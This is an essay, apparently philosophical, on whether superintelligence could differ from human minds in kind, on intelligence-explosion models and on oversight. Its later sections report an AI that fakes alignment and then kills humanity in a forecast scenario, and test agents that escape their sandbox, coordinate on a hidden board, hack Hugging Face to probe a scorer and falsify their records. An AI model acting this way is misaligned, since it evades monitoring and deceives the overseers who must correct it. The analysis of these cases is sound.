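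Bostrom thinks the three forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks but could all reach the same results in the end, because each could produce the others. Fast researchers, for example, could design a better kind of mind. The starting mind must already be able to do research, since a dog's mind would design nothing even if it were sped up. If Bostrom is right, ordinary people might also be able to reach whatever a quality superintelligence could reach by building one. But people who build a mind that understands something don't necessarily understand it themselves, just as Einstein's mother didn't come to understand relativity by giving birth to him.

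Only quality superintelligence could differ from us in kind, and even there "can't do in practice" might just mean that people would take too long. We can ask three questions about any capacity a superintelligence might have. Could a person with tools reach the same results with more time or effort? Would the person understand them? Does anything have this capacity now? If a person could reach and understand all the results, the capacity differs from ours only in degree.

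### Thousands of items in mind

People can hold about four chunks of information in mind at once. Sotala suggests that a digital mind could use extra parallel hardware as something like a larger working memory, following more trains of thought and weighing more considerations at once.

A mind beyond ours could notice more connections between facts. Four facts form 6 pairs, but a thousand form 499,500. A person who compared one pair every ten seconds would need about 58 days without sleep to get through them all. At the same rate, comparing every set of three would take her about 53 years. A computer could do the comparing if she could tell it what to look for. Once she had found a connection, she could easily understand it, because it would have only two or three parts.

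The information scientist Don Swanson made such a discovery in 1986. Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. Others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which causes painful attacks of cold fingers, have unusually thick blood. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson, who was not a doctor, put the findings together and proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later supported the idea. A mind that had both sets of papers in view might have seen the link at once, but Swanson was able to find it using a library.

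Some machines already have part of this capacity. Since 2024, some language models have been able to take in about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and each word they write can depend on any of them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list limited working memory among the well-known weaknesses of people compared with machines. But a model can have a text available without using all of it together. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues found that language models answered questions less accurately when the relevant passage was in the middle of a long input than when it was near the beginning or end.

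### Many variables at once

Finding two facts that belong together is easier than grasping how a thousand things affect each other. The academics Halford tested did no better than chance with five interacting variables. But a system with many more interacting variables can still be easy to understand. Suppose a lamp has a thousand switches and is off when they are all down, and flipping any switch turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on. The effect of each switch depends on the positions of the other 999, so all thousand interact. Yet a person can understand the whole system by knowing that the lamp is on when an odd number of switches are up.

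Now suppose the lamp follows no rule. To predict it, a mind would need a table with a row for each of the 2^1000 arrangements of the switches, or about 10^301 rows. No physical memory could hold that table, so no mind could predict the lamp. A gap in kind would require something in between, such as a system whose shortest rule has a few hundred parts that make sense only together, but nobody has a confirmed example.

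Predicting how proteins fold may be the nearest thing we have to a capacity beyond ours. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. Biologists could already work out these shapes in the laboratory, though each one often took months or years. They also understand the forces that hold a folded protein together, but they can't state a rule that leads from the order of the amino acids to the shape. AlphaFold contains about 93 million adjustable numbers, which may amount to such a rule, but nobody can work out the rule from them. The numbers may instead be only a large collection of useful patterns, in which case AlphaFold doesn't understand folding either.

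Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, are sensitive to patterns that people can't see. Critics often point out that an invisible change to a photograph can lead a classifier to give it an absurd label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who altered photographs invisibly until a classifier mislabelled them, for example by labelling a dog as a cat. They then trained a new classifier on the altered photographs, with the wrong labels. The new classifier recognised ordinary cats in unaltered photographs far better than chance, so the invisible changes contained real information about what cats look like.

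People can't see these patterns, but they can detect and use them with a computer, much as they use ultraviolet light. They can also learn how the patterns differ between cats and dogs. The classifier already has this capacity, and it doesn't seem to pick up anything about cats that people couldn't find out.

### A sense for computer code

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, lists advantages that other minds might have over ours. One is a new sensory modality, a built-in faculty like vision for a kind of information that our ancestors never encountered, such as computer code. People read programs by slow abstract reasoning, and he thinks the bugs in ordinary software show how awkward we are at it. A mind with a sense for code might program better than any person even if its general intelligence were fairly primitive.

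Sotala explains the idea with colour vision. A blue shirt reflects different light at noon than under a yellow lamp, but it looks blue in both because our visual system picks out what stays the same. A sense for code would likewise pick out what two programs have in common when they do the same job in different ways.

He gives the example of the Fibonacci sequence, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One program finds number 30, counting from zero, by first finding numbers 29 and 28. It finds each of those the same way, making about 2.7 million function calls in all. Another program starts with 0 and 1 and adds the latest two numbers 29 times. The programs look different, but both give 832,040.

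A programmer can work out that two programs always give the same answers and understand why. A sense for code would make this quicker, but it couldn't work for every pair of programs, because Turing's work implies that no method can always tell whether two programs agree.

Tools can also turn information into a form that suits a sense we already have. A photograph of a face can be stored as a list of a million numbers, one for the brightness of each dot. Someone who read one number a second would finish in about twelve days and still not see a face, but they would see it immediately if the numbers were displayed as a grid of shaded squares. Graphs do the same for tables of data. Fred Brooks, a computer scientist whom Sotala cites, thought software was unusually hard to visualize because any picture of a program shows only a small part of it.

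People can develop something like a new faculty through practice. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for us to have evolved an organ for it. Yet in people who learn to read, part of the visual cortex comes to specialise in written words, and fluent readers can hardly look at a word without reading it. Experienced programmers may similarly have the beginnings of a sense for code. Language models may have more of one, because they learn code from examples, the same way they learn prose. None of this suggests that a sense for code would reveal anything slow reasoning couldn't reach, although some other new sense might.

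### Reading and rewriting one's own mind

Yudkowsky notes that people can remember a birthday party but can't observe their brains storing the memory. They also can't observe how they form concepts, or turn down their boredom when they fill in a tax return. A mind made of software might be able to do all of this. A mind could hold a complete record of itself without paradox, since programmers have written programs that print their own full source code.

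But an AI that opened its own files might understand them as poorly as we understand brains. Engineers can look up every number in a language model and still not know what most of them do. Sotala accepts that much depends on the design. Engineers could build an AI to be easy to understand, whereas a copy of a human brain would be harder to modify. He adds that a digital mind could improve itself by trial and error. It could make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, change each one slightly, test them and delete the ones that were no better.

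He also warns that a mind grieving for its friends might edit itself to believe they were still alive, and would then see no reason to undo the change.

Crude versions of both abilities exist. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and its answers to related questions changed to match. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, inserted the internal pattern for a concept into the company's Claude models and asked whether they detected anything. The best model detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. In both cases people did the editing, and the models had only limited and unreliable access to their own workings.

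The ability to inspect and rewrite one's own mind is the most promising candidate for a gap in kind. People can do this only slowly and indirectly, through brain scans, drugs and therapy. A mind that could rewrite itself completely could in principle become any program its hardware could run. If some programs can never grasp certain ideas, such a mind could become a program that can, which a person could not do.

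Defenders of Deutsch could answer that this comparison is unfair. By the definitions used here, something that rewrites a person's mind doesn't count as a tool, because the result would be a different mind. The same rule has to apply to the machine. We should compare ourselves with each mind the machine becomes, and we would still need to know whether any of those minds could grasp something we couldn't.

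### Copied skills and merged memories

A person usually needs two or three decades of growing up and training before they can do productive work. Sotala points out that a digital mind could pass on a finished skill by copying it. If training a surgeon takes 10,000 hours, training a thousand takes ten million. If the same skill took up a terabyte, a connection carrying ten gigabits a second could send it to a thousand machines, one after another, in about nine days. The human surgeons would still acquire and understand the skill, so the difference is in the time required.

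Merging memories might give minds a capacity that teaching can't. Yudkowsky thinks that advanced AIs could share thoughts, memories and skills as their minds store them, without putting them into words. He suggests that the sharp line between a group and an individual may be peculiar to humans. Vinge considered such sharing essential to strong superhumanity, and imagined minds that could copy and merge pieces of themselves and whose self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem. Sotala and Valpola (2012) explore how separate human minds might merge once they ran on computers.

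Two people can already tell each other anything they can put into words. But an experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why, and a merged mind could combine her hunch with a heart specialist's. The nurse and the specialist could get some of the same benefit by comparing their hunches on many patients and seeing which proved right, but that would take them years.

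Yudkowsky also argues that people work in groups because nobody can build one big human. He says six people have a fair advantage over one person, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. This is a good reason to expect more from one large mind than from a group of small ones. But it suggests that a merged mind would differ from us in kind only if that mind would stand to a person as a person stands to a chimpanzee, which the critics deny.

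Something like merging already works with AI models. In 2022 Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues trained a model further on a particular task and calculated how much each of its numbers had changed. Adding those changes to another copy of the original model gave it the new skill, and adding the changes from two tasks gave it both skills, usually with only a small loss in performance. People cannot do this, though the skills in the experiment were ones people have, such as recognising objects in pictures.

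### Computing beyond Turing machines

A mind that could compute more than any Turing machine could get results that we couldn't get even with unlimited paper. For example, mathematicians believe that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but nobody has proved it. A simple program could check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first exception. A mind that could tell whether any given program ever stops would settle the question at once. No Turing machine can tell this for every program, so a person following rules with endless paper can't either.

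In 1939, Turing described machines with access to such a device, which he called an oracle, as a mathematical idea. Others have since looked for ways to build one. One proposal is a computer that spends one second on its first step, half a second on the next, a quarter of a second on the one after that, and so on, so that it would complete infinitely many steps in two seconds. But its 145th step would have to take less than 5 × 10^−44 seconds, which is so short that current physics can't describe what happens in it. Other proposals need infinitely precise measurements, or a computer that runs forever outside a black hole while its user falls in.

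No one knows of a physical way to build any of these machines. Quantum computers wouldn't help, since they compute the same functions as Turing machines and are only faster at some of them. An oracle's yes or no wouldn't include a reason, so its owner might know that a theorem was true without understanding why.

Minds that stay within Turing's limit could still be enormously fast. Sotala cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could perform at most about 10^40 operations a second. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 300 million billion years to match one second of that computer's work.

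### Are these all quantities?

A sceptic can describe every capacity on this list, except computing beyond Turing machines, as more of something we already have. Such a mind would have more memory, faster access to its own workings, quicker ways of sharing, and shortcuts for kinds of problem we solve slowly. Sotala discusses a 2010 paper in which Bach argued that companies, governments, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any person. He thought artificial general intelligence would make these organisations more powerful without changing what kind of thing they are.

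Sotala replies that an organisation can add people but can't make them think faster or design new mental faculties. It also tends to become less efficient as it grows, or to end up serving a small group inside it. These are good reasons to expect AI systems to outperform organisations. Only the new faculties suggest a difference in kind, but the sense for code turned out to be mainly a faster way to reach results that people could reach by reasoning.

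The strongest reply to the sceptic is that a large enough increase in brain size or computing power may produce abilities that nobody predicted. Someone who knew only that an ape's brain would grow, for example, would hardly have predicted algebra. According to Yudkowsky, skull capacity roughly tripled relative to body size over the five million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. The front part of the cortex also became twice as large as expected for a primate with a brain our size, so it grew about sixfold overall. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows sixfold in 3.9 years.

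We can't tell how much of the difference came from size, though, because the wiring changed as well. Yudkowsky grants that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware. Elephants don't do algebra, even though their brains are about three times as large as ours.

Language models provide a second case, and people can experiment on them. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that models failed at some tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, until they reached a certain size. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right 80 percent of the time. It will get the whole answer right about 11 percent of the time. If it improves to 99 percent per digit, that figure rises to about 90 percent. Steady progress on single digits would therefore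 look like a new ability to someone who needs the whole answer to be right.

Schaeffer's explanation makes the jumps less mysterious but doesn't remove them, because for many purposes only a correct answer is useful. A smooth increase in a quantity can therefore give a mind a new ability. But the abilities in these studies, such as arithmetic, are ones that people already had, partly because people wrote the tests and could test only for abilities they had thought of.

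## What a one-time threshold implies for an intelligence explosion

Nobody has to name a new mental capacity to argue for an intelligence explosion. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that many writers date to 1965, asked only for a machine far better than any person at the intellectual work people already do. He thought our survival depended on building one early. His argument has five steps:

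1. Some machine will far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine can design better machines than people can.
4. People designed it, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The same goes for each machine in turn, so intelligence will grow explosively.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that the repetition is only implicit in what Good wrote. Step 4 is reasonable as long as there is room to improve, because a better designer should be able to improve on the work of worse ones.

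Step 5 is weaker. Suppose the second machine scores 10 points more than the first on some test, and each later gain is half the one before. The gains are then 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total stays below 20 points however many machines are built. I. J. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, because ideas may get harder to find and other inputs may run short.

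A post on CITP, the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses chess to show how this could happen. If designing machines has diminishing returns like those of computing power in chess, a machine's rate of improvement might depend only on the logarithm of its intelligence. Ten times as much time would then yield roughly twenty times the intelligence, which is hardly faster than growth at a constant rate.

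But the apparent rate of progress in chess also depends on the scale. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. A program that gains 100 rating points a year improves at a constant rate by that measure, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise by about 78 percent a year. There is no agreed scale for intelligence, so we can't say whether its growth is linear or exponential until we choose one.

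### More speed and more copies

If Deutsch or Vinding is right, no machine in Good's series can reach a level of understanding above ours, though each can still have more speed, memory and knowledge than the last. Good (1962) had earlier given an example of this sort of self-improvement. He worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself "by becoming larger".

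Speed alone might be enough for an explosion. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers run on those computers, so each doubling makes them think twice as fast. The next doubling would take one year, then six months, then three, and the speed would become infinite after four years.

Nobody expects speed to become infinite, and Ord explains what would prevent it. Each round of improvement takes time, because someone has to make the chips or train the next model. Speed can become infinite only if the time per round shrinks toward zero quickly enough. If every round took at least a week, there would be at most 52 rounds a year, and speed would stay finite. That limit isn't very reassuring, because a quantity that starts at 10 and squares itself every round passes a million billion in four rounds.

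An explosion may not even need faster minds, because a company can run many copies of an AI researcher. Ord describes a model that several economists have used, which starts from Charles Jones's 1995 theory of how research produces ideas. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI labour a fixed stock of chips provides. The amount of research labour is then proportional to A, and efficiency improves at the rate

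dA/dt = k × A^λ × A^(1−β) = k × A^(1+λ−β)

The number λ is at most one, and it is lower the more the researchers duplicate each other's work. β is higher the faster ideas get harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, efficiency rises a thousandfold in about five years. If we swap the two values, the same rise takes about twenty-five years.

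The researchers in this model need only be as good as human researchers, so Ord says it describes a labour explosion and not an intelligence explosion. Deutsch and Vinding could accept the whole model, so their arguments don't rule out very rapid progress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecast in February that the leading AI companies would soon have hundreds of thousands of researchers and engineers, nearly all of them AI systems. If a hundred thousand of them worked around the clock, they would work as many hours as 420,000 people on a forty-hour week.

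Copies of one model may have much less to offer each other than the same number of people would, since they start with the same knowledge and probably the same blind spots. That would lower λ, perhaps by a lot.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and one machine in a basement

The threshold argument supports a second objection to Good. If humans succeeded because of language and culture, as Vinding says, then a single brilliant machine might be as limited as a brilliant hermit, who couldn't build a computer alone.

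Robin Hanson made a related case against Eliezer Yudkowsky in a debate on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could improve its AI until it overtook the rest of the world, and that this might take weeks or hours. Hanson thought this was very unlikely. He argued that useful minds depend on many small pieces of knowledge more than on a few deep insights. A small team would have to acquire all this knowledge itself, while its competitors could buy, copy and share what they needed.

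Hanson also estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people were foragers and every 900 years when most were farmers, and that it has doubled about every 15 years since industry began. Growth sped up about 250-fold and then about 60-fold, and no small group kept the new method to itself either time. Another speed-up of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

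Hanson sees no level of mind above ours, but he still thinks growth could become enormously faster. He thought the most likely cause was software copies of human brains, which are literally copied researchers. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one machine would leave everyone else behind.

Improvement could take off without any single leader. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) presents a mathematical model that compares AI research to an epidemic, which spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Suppose that when a lab improves by 10 units, it gains a further 7 units in the next round of development, and its ideas give a rival lab 4 units. Alone, each lab's gains would shrink from 10 to 7 to 4.9. With two such labs, each gains 7 units from its own work and 4 from the other's, so both go from 10 to 11 to 12.1. This is closer to Hanson's picture,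 in which progress happens across an economy.

Yudkowsky's best example on the other side is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with help from four strong players. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky says the game shows how badly human brains combine, since people can share ideas only through slow speech and writing. He is probably right about that, but Kasparov had studied centuries of other people's games, so his victory doesn't show what one brain can do without culture.

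The hermit comparison is also a poor fit for today's AI. Before it does any work, a language model learns from much of what people have written, and its copies can exchange files. If culture made humans powerful, AI systems already start with a large share of that culture.

### Chollet's essay

François Chollet put the cultural objection together with several others in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. (It had "impossibility" in its title when Yudkowsky answered it.) Its main premises are:

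1. Intelligence is always specialised for some situation, so there is no general intelligence.
2. A mind depends on its body and upbringing, so improving the brain alone does little.
3. The cleverest people don't have exceptional power, so people's surroundings limit them more than their brains do.
4. Most human intelligence is in books, tools and institutions. Civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI, and that AI will no more be able to build a greater one alone than any of us can.
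5. Systems that improve themselves run into bottlenecks, so their progress is usually linear.

Chollet supports the first premise with the no-free-lunch theorem, but the theorem doesn't rule out one learner being more general than another in the world we live in. In Yudkowsky's example, a program that always predicts heads with a probability of 73 percent is right for only one kind of coin. A program that counts past heads and tails can learn the bias of any coin, but unlike a person, it will never notice that a coin alternates between heads and tails.

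For the second premise, Chollet imagines putting a newborn human brain in an octopus's body, and doubts it would survive more than a few days. Yudkowsky replies that people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, just as they learned to fly aeroplanes. Every mind needs some experience, but not necessarily decades of it. This seems right, though it leaves open how much experience an AI would need in fields where experiments are slow.

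Yudkowsky answers the third premise with an argument from genetics. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each present in half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination strongly. Complicated abilities therefore have to be nearly universal in a species, and John von Neumann must have had much the same mental equipment as everybody else. His failure to take over the world is therefore not evidence about what a very different mind could do. This argument is convincing, but it also means that the differences between people are not evidence that a higher kind of mind exists.

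Go is a clear counterexample to the fourth premise, because AlphaGo Zero took three days to surpass what people had learned about the game over thousands of years. But Go is unusually easy to learn alone, because the rules determine exactly who won each game. A machine trying to design a better AI has to run expensive experiments to find out whether an idea works, and one trying to cure a disease may have to wait years for results from patients.

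The remaining issue is bottlenecks. Chollet claims that science progresses linearly, even though it builds on its own results. Yudkowsky agrees that this is roughly true of recent science, but he blames bureaucracy and points out that the world economy has grown exponentially despite every bottleneck. He also imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but can't run physical experiments any faster, and guesses that progress might speed up 50 times. By Amdahl's law, that means about 2 percent of the work would still go at its old speed. If it were 20 percent, progress would be only about five times as fast. So the dispute over the fifth premise is about how much of the work can't be sped up.

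Chollet has since moved closer to this framing. In 2019 he defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, and a machine could be more efficient at this than a person. In a later interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he says people can "absolutely" speed up any problem-solving process and that recursive self-improvement is real. He still expects no explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. In 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to build general AI and use it to speed up science.

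### Would a ceiling at human level be a coincidence?

Yudkowsky also has a positive argument, which starts from the energy brains use. A human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of its energy at rest. A larger brain spreads through a species only if it brings enough food or surviving children to make up for the extra energy it needs. Once further growth no longer does this, brains should stop growing. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, so Yudkowsky infers that additional brain tissue became more valuable over that time, presumably because the way brains worked was also improving. If small changes brought increasing gains in evolution, they might in engineering too.

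A supporter of Vinding can explain the same growth by culture. Suppose 100 grams of extra brain let a child learn twenty more techniques. That would be of little use in a group that knew only ten techniques, but very useful in one that knew two hundred. Brain tissue would then have become more useful because there was more to learn, not because larger brains were approaching some new level. We can't determine from the fossils alone which explanation is right.

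David Chalmers argued in 2010 that even if there is a limit to possible intelligence, there is little reason to think people are near it, since evolution is unlikely to have stopped just there. In his 2012 reply to critics, he summarised his view that superintelligent systems will exist within centuries unless specific conditions prevent it.

This is hard to dispute as a point about speed and memory, and Deutsch and Vinding don't. They say only that there is no further kind of mind, but Chalmers's argument requires something close to one. He defined superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument reaches it through a series of steps, in which each machine builds one that is somewhat more intelligent, perhaps by 10 percent.

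Anyone who believes in a one-time threshold can accept every such step and still deny that the steps add up to another gap like the one between people and mice. Chalmers can reply that small steps did add up to that gap once, since our distant ancestors were small mammals with brains not much better than a mouse's. Whether this could happen again is another form of the coincidence objection to Vinding, and an intelligence explosion wouldn't depend on the answer.

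### What AI companies measured in 2026

AI systems now do much of the work of building AI systems, so some of this can be measured. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's new code. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

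These figures measure how much of the work Claude does, not how much faster the work goes. If an AI writes 80 percent of the code and people need as long as before to check it, the company won't finish much sooner. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. In its September safety report for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

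Cunningham and his colleagues tried to work out how strong the feedback is by following an improvement around the loop. Better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI lets a company get more research done, and more research produces better software. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

From past models, they estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the score. They also estimate that software efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, each point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15 percent, so that 4.5 points come close to doubling it.

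Nobody has measured the real figure directly. The closest evidence is a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and his colleagues compared Opus 4.8, the newest Claude model they considered, with one from early 2025, when the benefit was about zero. The score had risen 16 points, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling the software's efficiency would raise research effort by only about half, and the next improvement would be smaller. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

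This estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too high because the engineers were judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is very probably an overestimate. It could be too low because 9 percent is an average over a year or more, and the benefit seems to have grown recently. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the gain would be 19 percent per point and the loop would already be self-sustaining. If the gain over those eight points was only twofold, the figure would be 9 percent again.

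In a July note for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, two of the paper's economists wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. This spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, but not how much faster AI is improving as a result.

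A more direct test comes from a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made the training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements, and METR estimated that each 1 percent gain took them about 16 hours of work. METR then gave six AI models the improved program and up to $10,000 each to spend on making it faster. According to The Decoder, AI agents had made only small contributions so far. The test was hard because the easy improvements had already been made, but a company whose AI has to build its successor would face the same difficulty.

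So far this evidence fits Chollet's bottlenecks better than Yudkowsky's expectation that they would soon be overcome. It also fits a feedback loop that is getting stronger but doesn't yet sustain itself. In Burtsev's model, fast progress isn't evidence that a system has become self-sustaining, and one that has may at first improve too slowly for anyone to notice. More chips can speed up progress without strengthening the feedback.

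In Burtsev's model, the point at which improvement sustains itself needn't coincide with any particular level of ability, so none of this shows whether a level of mind above ours exists. A rise in the figure from 9 to 20 percent next year could come from a large number of AI researchers who think much as people do, and minds of a higher kind might still be possible if a shortage of chips kept it at 9 percent.

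The comparisons with human researchers have the same limitation. Anthropic found that its model Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64 percent of cases in April, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models. That figure could reach 100 percent even if the researchers could understand every choice the model made once they saw the reasons.

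## Why understanding a stronger opponent may not prevent defeat

Even if Deutsch is right that people could eventually understand any plan a superintelligence might make, they could still lose to it. To stop a plan, people have to notice signs of it, work out what the signs mean before it is too late, and have an effective response.

Let W be the time from when people first notice a sign of a stronger opponent's plan to when they can no longer undo it. Let U be the time they need to understand the plan, and A the time they need to decide and act. Understanding saves them only if U + A < W. If Deutsch is right, U is always finite, but it could be a week or a thousand years, and his argument doesn't bear on A or W.

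### Explaining a lost game

Chess ratings predict results by the Elo formula. If a player's rating is D points below the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 700 points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^1.75), or about 1.7 percent of the available points. Over a hundred games, the weaker player might draw three and lose the rest.

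A grandmaster who loses to a chess program can usually explain afterwards how he lost. He can go back through the moves, find where his position began to worsen, and see what the program's moves were leading to. But explaining the loss is much easier than avoiding it. After the game, he knows there is a mistake to find, has plenty of time to look, and has only one sequence of moves to explain. During the game, he had to choose among about thirty legal moves each turn without knowing which choice would matter.

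A chess player can also understand in advance how they will lose and still be unable to prevent it. A player with only a king against a king and rook almost always loses within sixteen moves if the opponent plays correctly. Any club player can describe beforehand how this will happen, but more thinking time wouldn't help because no move would prevent the loss.

### 27 years in a day

An AI that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person would do about 27 years of thinking in a day. If a committee spent a week discussing the AI's latest proposal, the AI would have about 192 more years to think in the meantime. Aaronson pointed out in 2008 that we could follow such a mind in extreme slow motion. That would help people studying its reasoning afterward, but people competing against it couldn't slow the contest down to follow it.

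Suppose people could read a record of the AI's thoughts ten times as fast as they could have thought them. A thousand people would have to read around the clock to keep up, and somebody would still have to combine what they had read.

Speed alone doesn't give the AI control, though. Slower people can keep control as long as the AI can't act without them, for example if a person has to sign a form before it can spend money or run a machine. But waiting for people wastes most of the AI's speed, so anyone who wants to benefit from that speed has a strong reason to let it act alone.

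### The fall of Tenochtitlan

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, and by August 1521 he and his allies had taken Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Mexica (or Aztecs). In the historian Camilla Townsend's account, *Burying the White Gods* (2003), the Mexica ruler Moctezuma used scouts to track the Spaniards, and his people soon recognised that their main problem was technology. The Spaniards had steel, horses, guns and ocean-going ships. Townsend argues that the old story of the Mexica being helpless because they thought Cortés was a god grew up in the decades after the conquest.

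Accounts from both sides describe how quickly the Mexica adapted. Their warriors zigzagged to avoid gunfire, fixed captured Spanish blades to long poles, and drove stakes into the lake bed to stop Cortés's boats. But nobody could learn to make steel during a siege of less than three months, in a country with no iron mines or furnaces. Smallpox had also killed many people in the city the year before. Neither side understood the disease, but most of the Spaniards were immune because they had caught it as children.

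Other historians give more weight to smallpox, or to the tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities who fought beside the Spaniards. In all of these accounts, the Mexica lost for reasons other than being unable to understand their opponents' ideas. The two sides could talk through an interpreter, Malintzin.

The Spanish conquest of the Mexica is also an awkward example for people who fear superintelligence. The Mexica lost despite being as intelligent as the Spaniards, so the Spaniards' advantage didn't come from greater intelligence.

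### Plans that nobody sees

A plan can be easy to understand and still succeed if people don't know about it. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes an example from *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project. In one of the forecast's endings, an AI waits until its makers believe they have made it safe. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, and later kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

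Pinker finds this far-fetched and calls most such scenarios preposterous in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the forecast, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three.

However likely the plan is, it contains no difficult ideas, since people have always understood poison and treachery. The people in the story lose because a loyal AI and one pretending to be loyal would behave the same way until the end. As with the two laws about Austrian swans, even cleverer observers could not tell them apart without a different kind of evidence, such as a reliable way of reading the AI's reasoning.

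### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

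Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. About a month earlier, another team had seen agents going online without permission and using an improvised message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people who led the response to a related problem in early July didn't know about the board. They closed off the access they had found, but within days the agents had found another way.

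OpenAI's staff saw the first signs about six weeks before the attack but took about eight weeks from then to understand what was happening. U was longer than W, even though a security engineer could have followed everything the agents were doing.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), investigators sent by METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of the agents joined the attack. Nobody was following the message board, where an average of about nine messages a minute arrived day and night. One person reading two a minute would have fallen behind, but five people reading at a time could roughly have kept up, leaving aside the longer files.

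Explaining the agents' motive took longer. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded in August that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check whether they had cheated. OpenAI says its version of the scorer made no such check, so the effort gained them nothing.

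The investigators had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse most of it. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had made the record misrepresent their actions, though only on a small scale.

The incident supports Deutsch on one point, because people did come to understand what the agents were doing. Their plan to cheat in a test and hide it was a familiar kind of deception. But the agents were not superintelligent, and OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, so the incident is better evidence about poor monitoring than about a contest with a superior mind. OpenAI has since increased its monitoring, and says that safeguards must work as fast as the agents do.

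Faster detection doesn't help if the response is slow. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* covers a lawsuit filed on 16 November, which includes an allegation about an incident on 20 September, after the Hugging Face hack. According to the complaint, which no court has tested, OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes (a short U), but the training run continued for two more hours before people intervened (a long A).

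### Would artificial people be fellow citizens?

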